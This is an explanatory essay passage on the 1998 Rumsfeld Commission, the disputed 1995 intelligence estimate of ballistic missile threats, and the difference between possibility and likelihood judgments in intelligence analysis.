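# The Rumsfeld Commission of 1998 and the difference between what could happen and what is likely

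## How intelligence agencies estimate threats, and what was in dispute in the 1990s

Congress created the Rumsfeld Commission, formally the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, in the 1990s to judge how soon hostile countries could hit the United States with long-range missiles. It was a panel of outside experts chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. On 15 July 1998 it reported that a country such as North Korea or Iran could have such a missile about five years after deciding to build one, perhaps with little warning. Less than three years earlier, the US intelligence agencies had predicted that no country beyond the declared nuclear powers would, within 15 years, have a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states.

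The Commission's members and the agencies' analysts had access to the same classified information. Their conclusions seemed to contradict each other largely because the two groups were answering different questions. The agencies estimated what would happen, while the Commission asked what a hostile government could achieve once it decided to try.

### National Intelligence Estimates

The agencies gave their answer in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). The National Intelligence Council, which produces NIEs, calls them the agencies' "most authoritative written judgments" on national security. In the 1990s the Council consisted of 12 senior officers, who reported to the Director of Central Intelligence, the head of both the CIA and the wider group of intelligence agencies. *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, described an NIE as formally the director's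 own assessment. The heads of the other agencies concur in it, except where the text records their dissent.

The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes how an estimate is produced. The Council first circulates terms of reference, which set the questions and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies then review it together, which can take a long time. An agency that still disagrees can have its view printed in the text or in a footnote. The finished estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers, and the House and Senate intelligence committees. It covers only foreign developments. The drafters do not compare American forces with foreign ones, and they usually know little about their own government's plans.

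All this work may have little influence on policy. According to a 2004 internal review quoted by the Congressional Research Service, NIEs had seldom affected policy much, though their readers had often used them to promote their own agendas. An estimate written for a dispute over missile defence was always likely to be used that way.

### What could happen and what is likely

In March 1951 the agencies issued an NIE warning that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility." A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the CIA's Board of National Estimates, what odds the board had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was jolted because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the same sentence, and found that their figures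 ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent proposed a remedy, which was to separate the vocabulary of probability from that of possibility. "Probable" would mean a chance of about 75 percent, give or take 12, and "almost certain" about 93 percent, give or take 6. "Possible" would carry no odds and would describe something neither certain nor excluded, whose chances the analyst could not estimate any further. Some of his colleagues thought the scheme gave language a bogus precision, and the agencies never adopted it as a fixed code. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed how people understood such terms and found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on the rest.

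Kent gives the example of a race between ten horses, one of which has only three legs. Any of the ten could win, but the odds against the three-legged horse are overwhelming. Calling its victory possible is a *possibility judgment*, a statement of what could happen, while calling it wildly improbable is a *likelihood judgment*, a statement of how probable the event is. Both judgments are true of the same horse, so they do not contradict each other. Kent's table of synonyms lists "could" under "possible" and "likely" under "probable", and the later missile dispute was over the words "could" and "likely".

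Kent thought the word "possible", used without odds, was useful rather than weak or evasive. Governments hide what analysts most want to know, so on some grave matters analysts have no basis for giving odds. Calling an event possible can still prompt readers to make contingency plans. But he warned that readers stop paying attention if analysts have already given them a great many unimportant possibilities.

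Intelligence analysts separate *capability*, what an actor is able to do, from *intention*, what it wants or has decided to do. So when they judge that a country could do something, they usually add the condition "if it decided to." For example, the 1995 missile estimate judged that India, Israel and Japan were each capable of building an intercontinental missile within about five years if motivated, but that none of them was likely to do so. As far as anyone could tell, none intended to.

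Capability is generally easier to observe than intention. Before the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, American agencies could watch the troops gather but could not tell whether Moscow would use them, according to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a retrospective on its Cold War estimates. In 1962 the agencies agreed unanimously that Soviet leaders probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba. Reconnaissance aircraft then photographed medium-range missiles going in, before the Soviet crews had finished the work. The agencies had misjudged Soviet intentions, but the United States still had enough *warning time*, the interval between noticing a threat in development and the moment when the other side can use it. A government that trusts its warning time can tolerate being wrong about intentions for a while.

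### Team B

The best-known dispute over NIEs before the 1990s began with a bad assumption about Soviet intentions. In the mid-1960s the drafters assumed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. In 1964 they forecast that it would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers in mid-1970. The actual number was 1,371. Even the Air Force, which had dissented with a higher forecast, had predicted no more than 900.

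By 1975 some of the president's outside advisers on intelligence had lost patience and proposed that independent experts re-estimate Soviet forces from the same secret data. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, put them off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Three panels examined missile accuracy, air defence and Soviet objectives. The name "Team B" now usually refers to the panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. According to its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel was to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the National Intelligence Estimates allowed. That is an odd brief for an estimate, because a good case can be made for a conclusion that is probably false.

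The panel argued forcefully that within ten years Soviet leaders might well expect to have enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. Its conclusions soon leaked to the press.

Two years later, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability and Objectives* (1978) found outside review legitimate and the exchanges on technical questions useful. But it also found that the panel on objectives had drawn its members from one segment of opinion, so its outcome was settled in advance. The agencies, it added, had weakened their own position by sending fairly junior analysts to debate well-known and articulate opponents.

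Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He wrote that worst-case analysis had value, but that an NIE also had to give the director's "own best judgment of what is actually likely to happen". Senators Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Malcolm Wallop defended the panel. Moynihan argued that if the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been so wrong, it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with them. Wallop objected that the committee had declined to say which side was right about the Soviet Union, and that nobody can grade an estimate without asking whether it is accurate.

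Later evidence contradicted much of what Team B claimed. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the figure was 235. It forecast a mobile missile defence that never appeared. It described a relentless military build-up when, as it later emerged, Soviet leaders had just cut the growth of military spending. The agencies had found no sign of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines without sound, and the panel treated that absence of evidence as ominous. That reasoning is very hard to refute, since finding nothing counts in its favour. According to the CIA retrospective, virtually all of the panel's criticisms of the NIE proved wrong.

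The CIA was assessing the work of its own critics, but Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reached a similar result from Soviet archival documents. American estimates had substantially overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the Soviet force could not have carried out a successful first strike. His data strongly suggest that Moscow never tried to acquire that ability. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* made public interviews in which nearly all the former officials recalled believing that the United States was preparing to strike first.

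This does little to vindicate the regular estimators. Every year from 1974 to 1986, their NIEs overstated how fast the Soviet Union was modernising its strategic forces. For some years they also overrated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, based on Soviet tests and independently of Team B's arguments. The complaint that prompted the exercise was therefore fair about the 1960s, but by the time anyone acted on it, the estimates had begun to overstate the threat rather than understate it.

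### From a Scud to an intercontinental missile

In the 1990s concern shifted from the Soviet arsenal to poorer countries with much simpler weapons, and the dispute over these depended on engineering. A ballistic missile burns its propellant early in the flight and then coasts to its target, so its range depends on its speed when the engines stop. American agencies call a missile short-range if it flies less than 1,000 km, medium-range from 1,000 to 3,000 km, intermediate-range from 3,000 to 5,500 km, and an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) above that. Parts of Alaska lie about 5,000 km from North Korea, and Honolulu about 7,000 km. A missile from Iran would need a range of some 10,000 km to reach any part of North America.

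The missile that most of these countries started from was the Scud, a Soviet design with a single stage and, in its common version, a range of around 300 km. Enlarging a Scud does not produce an ICBM, for a reason that the technical annex of the CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995) explains with the standard rocket equation:

speed gained = specific impulse × ln (weight at ignition ÷ weight at burnout)

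Specific impulse measures how much push a kilogram of propellant gives. A missile's speed depends on its weights through a logarithm, so each extra kilogram of propellant adds less speed than the last. The missile must also carry its emptying tanks to the end of the burn. Staging reduces this problem by dropping weight the missile no longer needs during flight.

A hypothetical 30-tonne missile has 25 tonnes of propellant, 4 tonnes of tanks and engines, and a 1-tonne payload, with a specific impulse of 2,500 newton-seconds per kilogram. As a single stage, it burns down from 30 tonnes to 5 and gains about 4.5 km per second. If the same materials are divided into two stages, the missile sheds 3.2 tonnes of empty hardware after burning its first 20 tonnes of propellant, and the two burns together give about 6.1 km per second. Ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb, the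 range increases from roughly 2,450 km to 5,500 km. The two-stage missile is more complex, because one stage has to break away cleanly and the next has to ignite in flight.

Most of the 1995 drafters thought propulsion was the hardest obstacle for a poorer country. An ICBM needs more energetic propellants than a Scud does, and large solid-fuel motors tend to crack unless their makers have years of experience. A minority thought guidance was harder. A miss of tens of kilometres might be acceptable with a nuclear warhead, but developing a guidance system at home could take ten years or more. The drafters expected that a determined country could buy one abroad within five years. Foreign help could therefore change a forecast by years, and it was the hardest part of the problem for analysts to foresee.

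The warhead must also survive *re-entry* into the atmosphere at several times the speed of a Scud warhead. The drafters considered this the easier part because information about heat shields was widely available and a large, blunt re-entry vehicle would be adequate.

Payload matters as much as any of these factors because it is part of the weight at burnout, so a lighter warhead lets the same missile fly farther. GAO cites an intelligence judgment that one country could extend the range of an existing missile by 90 percent by cutting its payload by 70 percent. A range figure is therefore of little use without a payload weight, particularly for missiles meant to carry first-generation nuclear weapons, which are heavy.

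A *space launch vehicle*, a rocket for putting satellites into orbit, has propulsion and guidance similar to an ICBM's but lacks the re-entry vehicle. A country can build one openly, for peaceful purposes, and learn much of what it would need for a weapon. A satellite programme is therefore evidence of growing capability, but it leaves unclear whether the country intends to build a missile.

### Why the date mattered

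The year in which a new missile threat would arrive mattered in Washington because a treaty restricted missile defenses. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory against ballistic missiles, and a 1974 protocol limited each side to a single defended area with at most 100 launchers. The reasoning was that a country with an effective defense might feel free to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to overcome it. Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983 challenged that agreement because it aimed to stop a large Soviet attack.

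After the Soviet Union collapsed, proposals for national missile defence shrank to a system that could stop a handful of missiles launched by accident, without authority, or on the orders of a small hostile state. Such a system would still have cost many billions of dollars, and it would have strained the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty if it covered the whole country. The Republicans who took control of Congress in January 1995 wanted a firm date for deployment, while President Bill Clinton wanted to keep the treaty, develop the technology and decide later whether to deploy it.

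Deciding later is sensible only if warning time is longer than the time it takes to build the defence. A forecast of 15 years without a new missile threat therefore favoured Clinton's position, while a forecast of five years with little warning would have weakened it. The 1995 estimate's opening note describes it as support for decisions on missile defence. In December 1995, a month after the estimate was finished, Clinton vetoed a defence bill that would have required a nationwide system by 2003, citing among other reasons that the intelligence agencies foresaw no such threat in the coming decade.

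## The 1995 missile estimate and its first two reviews

The agencies finished their missile estimate, NIE 95-19, in November 1995. The public knew it only through summaries and testimony until May 2024, when the CIA released the text with many passages blacked out. NIE 95-19 predicted without hedging that, over the next 15 years, no country outside the declared nuclear powers "will develop or otherwise acquire" a missile able to reach Canada or the 48 contiguous states.

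The 1995 estimate covered 18 countries. It left out Russia, China, France and Britain, except to assess the danger of an unauthorized Russian or Chinese missile launch, which it judged remote. It also left out terrorist attacks, drones and missiles fired from within North America. For the 18 countries, it took the politics of 1995 more or less as given. According to its opening note, the estimate "did not attempt to account for alternative economic and political futures" and did not consider what would follow if Korea reunified.

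The restriction to 48 states mattered. North Korea was developing a two-stage missile that American analysts called the Taepo Dong 2, and the drafters estimated its range at 4,000 to 6,000 km. At 6,000 km it could hit parts of Alaska and the far western Hawaiian islands, though not Honolulu. The drafters said so just below their main judgment, but the qualification soon dropped out of the political debate. In his veto message, Clinton (1995), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, cited the agencies' forecast as a reason not to build a defence for "all 50 States". The estimate supported that argument for the 48 states but not for Alaska, because the drafters thought the earliest the Taepo Dong 2 could be operational was between 2000 and 2005.

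### Why the drafters expected no new threat

The estimate based its case mainly on engineering. North Korea had the most advanced missile programme of any hostile developing country, but to reach the 48 contiguous states it would need new engines and better guidance, and it would have to pay for them out of a failing economy. It also had nowhere to test a long-range missile without flying it over Russia, China, South Korea or Japan. Iran was working towards medium-range missiles with North Korean, Russian and Chinese help. The estimate judged that an Iranian ICBM would take at least 15 years, and that an Iraqi one would take as long even if sanctions ended and Iraq received substantial foreign assistance. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had once spoken publicly of wanting an ICBM "to attack New York", but his engineers had been trying since the 1970s to build a short-range missile and had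 produced only unguided rockets.

The drafters also considered why a government might want an ICBM. More than 30 countries had acquired ballistic missiles, mostly to deal with their neighbours, gain prestige or sell abroad, and shorter-range missiles served those purposes. A few nuclear-armed ICBMs might deter the United States from intervening in a regional war, but the missiles would be expensive, and building them would invite sanctions or an attack on the programme before it was complete. The drafters also expected plenty of warning, since they thought they would probably detect any home-grown programme many years before deployment.

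The drafters called foreign help "a wild card" because it could upset their timelines. They relied partly on the Missile Technology Control Regime to contain it. Under this voluntary arrangement, which dates from 1987, supplier countries limit exports of missiles and missile parts. The drafters also expected that no country with ICBMs would sell any, partly for fear that a buyer might turn them against the seller. They did not think buying a space launch vehicle would save much time, since fitting new guidance and a re-entry vehicle to an unfamiliar rocket would be roughly as hard as building an ICBM.

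Yet the drafters also reported that China was still transferring useful technology despite promising to follow the regime's rules, and that the Russian government might be unable to stop its aerospace companies from selling abroad. Such a wild card is hard to reconcile with a flat statement about what no country will do. The drafters seem to have thought that help could speed up a programme, but not by enough to produce an ICBM within 15 years. They did not work out in the released text how much help would make the forecast wrong. The Commission later replied that foreign assistance was a normal feature of these programmes, not a wild card.

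### Possibilities in the body of the estimate

The full estimate showed more disagreement among the agencies than its key judgments did. Some analysts thought North Korea was unlikely to test the Taepo Dong 2 before 2000 and could not have it operational before 2005. Others thought a first test could come as early as 1996 and that the missile could then be operational by 2000. The agencies were similarly split over the smaller Taepo Dong 1. One group thought North Korea could test it at any time. The other expected a first test around 1997 and suspected that the missile might only be a way to try out staging.

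The estimate also described how its main judgment might be wrong. If North Korea had a more aggressive programme than the drafters thought likely, and it progressed "faster than we think is possible", the country might have an operational missile with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 km as early as 2010. Substantial foreign help would make that faster pace more likely. A 10,000 km missile could reach the American west coast from North Korea.

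This possibility judgment is odd because, taken literally, it describes what could happen if something impossible happened first. The drafters presumably meant that they were not completely sure of the limits of North Korean engineering. If so, they had good reason to mention it, but it also means they were not completely sure of their main judgment. In their closing section they wrote only that the likelihood of any developing country building an ICBM by 2010 was "low", which is a likelihood judgment and a weaker claim than "no country will".

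### How certain the agencies were

The first outside review examined this discrepancy. In February 1996 Floyd Spence, who chaired the House Committee on National Security, asked GAO to check the estimate against two 1993 NIEs, 93-17 and 93-19. GAO's reviewers read all three but could not question the people who wrote them. The office of the Director of Central Intelligence refused them access to the National Intelligence Council because, it said, Congress had given oversight of intelligence to other bodies. The Departments of State and Defense also refused access to their records. The reviewers could not learn whether the Council had official standards for an NIE, so they compiled five of their own from the published views of nine current or former senior intelligence officials, the reports of three independent commissions and a CIA guide for analysts.

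| GAO's standard for an objective NIE | NIE 95-19 | The 1993 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Give odds for key judgments where feasible, and do not overstate certainty | Not met | One judgment in 93-17 had odds (10 to 30 percent); 93-19 had none |
| State assumptions explicitly | Not met | Mostly not met |
| Develop alternative futures | Not met | Met by both |
| Allow dissent | Met, with 12 dissents | Met, with 23 dissents in 93-19 and 2 in 93-17 |
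| Note important gaps in information | Met | Met by both |

*Alternative futures* are less likely scenarios that analysts examine because they would overturn the estimate if they occurred. One official gave GAO the example of asking what would happen if countries stopped honouring the export rules.

GAO's main finding was that the estimate's main judgment was worded with more certainty than the drafters' own caveats could support. The reviewers read the word "will" in that judgment as a claim of 100 percent certainty. Yet the drafters had written near the start that there were "substantial uncertainties" in any long-term projection, and they had included a section on what the agencies did not know. A similar earlier study had been more cautious. The CIA declassified its findings in November 1993 in a letter to Congress, *Missile Threats* (1993). According to GAO, the study rated as "low"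 the probability that any further country would be able to strike the continental United States within 15 years.

The agencies answered at a public hearing on 4 December 1996, printed as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Analysis of the Long Range Missile Threat to the United States* (1997). John McLaughlin, the National Intelligence Council's vice chairman for estimates, said the drafters had assumed that readers would take a sentence under the heading "Key Judgments" as a judgment. He thought it might have been received differently if they had written that they "judge" that no country would build such a missile. But he did not disown their confidence. He said that analysts usually hedge. The last group to come to him so sure of something had wanted to open a 1990 estimate by predicting that Yugoslavia would break up violently within 18 months, and he was glad he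 had let them.

David Osias, who had overseen the drafting, gave the committee numbers that the estimate had lacked. He said the agencies try to use a 90 percent confidence interval, a range of dates with a 5 percent chance that the event comes earlier and a 5 percent chance that it comes later. For every country they had considered, even the early end of the range for deploying an ICBM fell after 2010. On technical grounds alone, each country therefore had less than a 5 percent chance of deploying one by 2010, and its chances fell further once analysts allowed for cost and motive. Osias acknowledged that the exercise was somewhat subjective.

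That is a serious defence of the forecast, but it does not quite justify the wording. The main judgment covered every country at once, so small chances add up. If North Korea, Iran and Iraq each had an independent 5 percent chance, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 14 percent (1 − 0.95³). Osias's 5 percent was a ceiling, so in his view the real figure was lower. Kent's "almost certain" would have suited the judgment well, but the drafters used stronger wording. Osias also described these calculations as covering missiles that could reach Alaska and Hawaii, which is hard to reconcile with the dates of 2000 to 2005 that the drafters had given for the Taepo Dong 2.

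Osias also said that Lieutenant General Malcolm O'Neill, who ran the Pentagon's Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and was among the officials who requested the estimate, had asked for the earliest deployment dates that anyone could reasonably expect. The agencies would have preferred to give the most likely dates. This complicates the contrast with the Commission's later report, because most of the dates in NIE 95-19 were already pessimistic. Osias argued that nearly everything in the estimate was a kind of alternative scenario. He added that such dates should move later as analysts learn more, since each has a 95 percent chance of being too early.

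If he was right, the estimate addressed a question closer to "how soon could it happen?" than its critics supposed. But it omitted both the confidence interval and the 5 percent figure, so a reader who saw "will" could not know that the word was based on a calculation of the earliest plausible date.

### Unstated assumptions and the 1993 estimates

With help from Richard Speier, a former Pentagon and arms control official, GAO's reviewers looked for beliefs on which the estimate depended but which the drafters had presented as findings. They listed several:

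- The export regime would go on significantly limiting missile transfers.
- No country with ICBMs would sell them.
- Three countries with the skill and money to build an ICBM would not be interested in one that could reach the United States.
- Any ICBM programme would need about five years of flight tests.
- Nobody was likely to attack with cruise missiles from ships off the coast.

The support for some of these was thin. The estimate gave one paragraph to the belief that nobody would sell an ICBM, citing the export regime and the fear that a buyer might turn on the seller. It did not examine whether the regime's members had followed its rules in the past. Osias rejected the criticism at the hearing, saying that these were assessments, some of them admittedly brief, and that nobody had disguised them. A reader could not check them from the text, whatever they are called.

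GAO also noticed that the estimate gave a range for the Taepo Dong 2 but no payload weight. McLaughlin told the committee that the agencies generally assumed a warhead of 1,000 or 1,200 kg, with an early nuclear weapon in mind. R. James Woolsey, who had been Director of Central Intelligence when the 1993 estimates came out, replied that "you can get a lot of anthrax into 500 kilograms". Osias said the agencies had looked at lighter warheads and found that they added a little to the Taepo Dong 2's range but didn't change the basic conclusions.

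Several members of Congress believed that the agencies had reversed themselves since 1993. GAO found that the judgments in the three estimates differed greatly in wording but did not contradict one another. The earlier estimates pointed out unwelcome and unlikely outcomes more often. They were also more than three times as long, gave more evidence, and were classified at a higher level. In 93-19, one department had dissented from the forecasts about ICBMs and space launch vehicles, and its view was very similar to what all the agencies agreed on two years later.

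McLaughlin pointed out that neither of the 1993 estimates had been mainly about ballistic missiles. He said their dates were for when a country might begin an ICBM programme, while the 1995 dates were for when it might finish one. Some projections had moved by a few years because of new information, which he would describe only in private. The Acronym Institute's report on the hearing quoted one witness as saying that North Korea's programme was moving more slowly than analysts had expected in 1993. The agencies therefore had some reason to become more relaxed, but the 1995 estimate did not explain the change, so a less flattering explanation remained possible.

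### The charge of politicisation

The less flattering explanation was that the estimate was reassuring because the White House had wanted it to be. One senator said on the Senate floor that the administration had "dramatically influenced" the estimate. Spring (1996), in *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the administration may have wanted to justify cutting the national missile defence budget by some 80 percent in 1993.

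Spring had some good objections to the estimate. He pointed out, for example, that China had sold intermediate-range missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1988, which made the estimate's confidence that nobody would sell an ICBM look odd. His evidence for political interference was much weaker. For the coming vote, he wrote, it was enough to know that "the possibility exists" that someone had "cooked" the assessment. He was treating interference as likely because it was possible. It is always possible that politicians have pressured analysts, so the same argument could discredit any estimate.

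A second review, by an independent panel that Congress had required, examined whether officials had interfered, which GAO had not done. John Deutch, then Director of Central Intelligence, chose Robert Gates, a former director, to chair the panel. Its other members included the physicist Sidney Drell and Henry Rowen, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council. The panel found no evidence of politicisation in its unanimous report, released as the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996). It called it irresponsible to attack analysts' integrity without evidence merely because one disagreed with their conclusions.

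The panel was harder on the analysts' managers, whose work it said had produced a "politically naive" estimate. It was easy to predict that both sides in the missile defence dispute would seize on the estimate, yet senior officials had taken little part in preparing it. They had let the title change several times during drafting, and each change had narrowed the subject. The missile defence organisation had asked about threats to the United States, and the military's Space Command had also asked about threats to forces and allies overseas, but the final text dealt only with North America. The panel thought it "foolish from every possible perspective" not to consider Alaska and Hawaii more fully.

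Work on the estimate had also gone badly. After months of delay, the original drafter left and the first draft needed rewriting. The Council then rushed the final version through in the autumn of 1995. Osias said it rushed mainly because a member of Congress had written to the Secretary of Defense asking where the estimate was. According to the panel, the Council's vice chairman for estimates warned in October 1995 that the analysis was too thin for such an important subject. McLaughlin had held that post since July, and he defended the estimate before the Senate 14 months after the warning.

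### A stronger case than the one presented

The panel's most surprising finding was that the agencies had better evidence for their conclusion about ICBMs than they put in the estimate. The analysts' briefings persuaded Gates and his colleagues more than the text did. The drafters could have pointed out that China took more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs, and that India took more than 15 to develop a space launch vehicle. They could have distinguished between acquiring parts and making them work together, which would take a long time even if a country bought the parts secretly and hired foreign engineers. They could also have been firmer about testing. No country had ever developed a multi-stage long-range missile without flight tests, and the tests nearly always took several years. The panel could not imagine a government risking perhaps most of its nuclear material on a missile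 it had never flown.

The reviewers who were most critical of how the estimate was prepared agreed with its central forecast, though they worded it differently. They wrote that before 2010 the United States was "unlikely" to face an ICBM that a developing country had built and tested itself, even with foreign parts and advice. They would not rule out that Russia or China might change course within 15 years and sell a complete missile. They noted that ten years earlier, most people would have laughed at the idea that the Soviet Union could disappear within five years.

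### Capability for one missile, motive for the other

The panel thought the drafters had neglected motive, since they had discussed only deterrence and prestige, and those only briefly. This neglect was a habit from the Cold War, when the Soviet arsenal was so large that analysts could concentrate on what it could do and leave aside the bitterly disputed question of what Moscow wanted. The purpose of a poor country's first few missiles affects their engineering. A government that wants to terrorise a city needs much less accurate guidance than one that wants to hit a military base. The panel could even imagine a country assembling something that looked like an ICBM and never testing it, since the threat alone might deter the United States.

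This criticism was a little too strong. The estimate had listed shortcuts that a less demanding government might take, including guidance just good enough to hit the right country, a crude re-entry vehicle and a short test programme. It also recorded a dissent from analysts who thought any such country would want something better. But it did not go on to consider a government that might be content with a missile that merely looked usable.

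Neglecting motive weakened the estimate more in its treatment of cruise missiles, which fly under power all the way to the target, like small pilotless aircraft. The estimate predicted that several countries, some of them hostile, would have land-attack cruise missiles by 2005. Someone could fire them from a freighter off the American coast, so range would not be an obstacle. The estimate accepted that this was technically feasible but judged it unlikely because a government would doubt that the mission would succeed.

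The panel called this inconsistent. The analysts said that hostile countries could not build ballistic missiles, and so hardly asked whether they would want to. They agreed that hostile countries could use cruise missiles, but dismissed the danger because they could not see why anyone would. An attack requires both means and motive, so it can be reasonable in principle to reject one threat for lack of means and another for lack of motive, but these two dismissals were not equally well supported. The first was based on years of technical work, while the second depended on a view of foreign governments' motives that the drafters had barely examined. The panel thought of several reasons why a government might choose a cruise missile.

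Osias replied that cruise missiles had received two and a half of the estimate's 23 pages and a table of the known programmes. This answered a complaint about coverage but did not address the inconsistency. McLaughlin reasoned the same way when senators asked about biological warheads. He accepted that a biological weapon might be easier to make than a nuclear one, but he doubted that anyone would pay for an ICBM to deliver it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had attacked Tokyo with chemicals by much simpler means.

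### The proposal for a red team

The panel wrote that the drafters had failed to ask what would happen if an adversary took a route that the agencies did not expect. Gates told the committee that every major error in the estimates of the previous 30 or 40 years had come from forecasting a single outcome. In the mid-1980s, he said, the agencies discovered Chinese medium-range missiles in Saudi Arabia only when they were almost ready for use. Later they underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme because their experts did not expect Saddam Hussein to enrich uranium with calutrons, an antiquated technology that the United States had abandoned in the 1940s. Gates blamed "western technological arrogance", the assumption that there was one best way to build a weapon and that everyone would use it.

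The panel proposed a *red team*, a group of inventive technical people who would look for ways an adversary could threaten the United States with missiles before 2010. Regularly repeating the exercise would give the government time to respond to whatever the team found. Woolsey wanted to go further and have young scientists and engineers assemble what they could from parts on the international market, and he expected the results to be shocking.

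Gates was wary of repeating Team B, which he thought had set back the use of outside critics by a decade because the agencies saw it as a stacked panel that others had forced on them. He wanted the agencies to commission the red team themselves and staff it with outsiders. Analysts would accept that more easily, but the agencies would be choosing their own critics. A red team can also only show what is possible. If Woolsey's engineers had built a working missile from commercial parts, analysts would still have had to judge whether any government was likely to do the same.

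Osias considered what would happen if the agencies were wrong. He thought they would still be "in the ball park" if the real interval was ten years or more. In his view, a country could get an ICBM sooner only if Russians built the factory, ran it and made the missiles, and building the factory alone would take too long. This was a short alternative future of the kind that GAO had asked for, and it would have been useful in the estimate.

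### Whose job it was to consider the cost of being wrong

Woolsey thought the agencies might have answered their question well enough, but that the question was too narrow. He told the committee it was plausible that no currently hostile country would, within 15 years, develop its own ICBM of standard design that could hit the lower 48 states. But each of those qualifications limited what anyone could conclude about missile defence. Woolsey said Clinton had made a serious error if he had drawn a general conclusion from such a narrow document.

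Arlen Specter, the committee's chairman, told Osias that even if no threat was likely before 2010, that did not mean the country could wait until then for a defence, because the consequences of a mistake might be too serious. Osias preferred not to answer as an intelligence officer. McLaughlin answered for him that the estimate was "politically neutral", and that policymakers should weigh the consequences of error along with what the agencies told them.

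This division of labour was reasonable, but it only works if policymakers know how large the chance of error is. The agencies left that out in 1995, and Osias supplied it a year later under questioning. The agencies still kept to their conclusion. Disarmament Diplomacy's *CIA Reaffirms Missile Threat Assessment* (1997) reports that the CIA defended the 15-year forecast again in written answers it first sent to the committee in June 1997.

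## How the Rumsfeld Commission worked and what it concluded

According to Cerniello, in *Rumsfeld Panel Releases Report on Missile Threat to U.S*, Congress disliked the conclusion of the 1995 estimate and put two reviews into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1997. The Gates panel carried out one, and the Rumsfeld Commission carried out the other, which was much larger. The act gave the Commission six months from its first meeting to assess the existing and emerging ballistic missile threat to the United States.

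According to the Commission's *Charter and Organization*, the members took "the United States" in that instruction to mean all 50 states, whereas the main judgment of NIE 95-19 had covered only 48. They also counted missiles fired from ships, submarines or aircraft near the coast, and missiles that a hostile country placed in a third country to shorten the distance. Broadening the definition of a threat can only bring the earliest possible date forward, because almost anything that met the 1995 definition also met the new one. The broader definition therefore accounts for part of the gap between the two forecasts, regardless of the evidence the Commission examined.

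The members did not assess cruise missiles, and the act did not ask them what the country should do about the threat.

### Nine members and their disagreement about missile defence

Leaders of both parties in the House and Senate nominated the members, and George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, appointed them. The Republicans chose six and the Democrats three, according to Garwin (1998), in *What we did*. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped build the hydrogen bomb, was one of the Democrats' choices. The others were Barry Blechman, an arms control official under President Carter, and General Lee Butler, who had commanded the country's strategic nuclear forces. The Republicans' nominees were:

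- Donald Rumsfeld, the chairman
- Paul Wolfowitz, a former head of policy at the Pentagon
- William Graham, Reagan's science adviser
- William Schneider, a former under secretary of state
- General Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff
- R. James Woolsey, the former Director of Central Intelligence who had told the Senate that the 1995 question was too narrow

Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official and severe critic of the Commission, writes in *Rumsfeld Reprise* that Congress traditionally divided seats on such commissions in proportion to party strength. He says the Republican majority broke with this practice to get six of the nine seats. Scarborough (2004), in a book on Rumsfeld's return to office, counts five Republicans and four Democrats, probably because he counted Woolsey, who had served Clinton, as a Democrat.

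Most members leaned towards missile defence, but the Commission was less one-sided than the Team B panel on Soviet objectives. Garwin and Blechman had long supported the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. According to Scarborough, Rumsfeld won over Garwin and other sceptics by making clear that the Commission would assess the threat without addressing how to respond to it. The members agreed that anyone could add a dissenting footnote, preferably with the support of at least one colleague, but no one added one.

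In *The Growing Ballistic Missile Threat*, the published record of a Heritage Foundation panel, Rumsfeld (1999) explained that he wanted unanimity because most of the report was secret. Readers can weigh the arguments in a divided public report for themselves, but people can simply dismiss a divided report that is secret.

The commissioners still disagreed about missile defence. At a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in October 1998, Blechman said he favoured a limited defence, provided the United States renegotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia. Graham thought the country would never have an effective defence while its policy rested on the treaty. Rumsfeld said that weakness was provocative and that events had overtaken Clinton's plan to decide in 2000 whether to deploy a defence. Garwin opposed the system then under development because he thought an enemy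 could defeat it by hiding a warhead inside a large balloon. He insisted that the report be read as neutral on missile defence.

Because the commissioners disagreed so much about the remedy, they probably had not all reasoned backwards from the policy they wanted. Their agreement is weaker evidence of whether anyone was likely to build the missiles, because they did not estimate how likely that was.

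### Access to secrets

Blechman told Scarborough that the CIA's briefers at first gave the Commission "pap", at about the level of a talk to a local service club. Rumsfeld complained to Tenet, and the members then got better information and office space at CIA headquarters. Over six months they heard about 200 briefings from more than 300 people.

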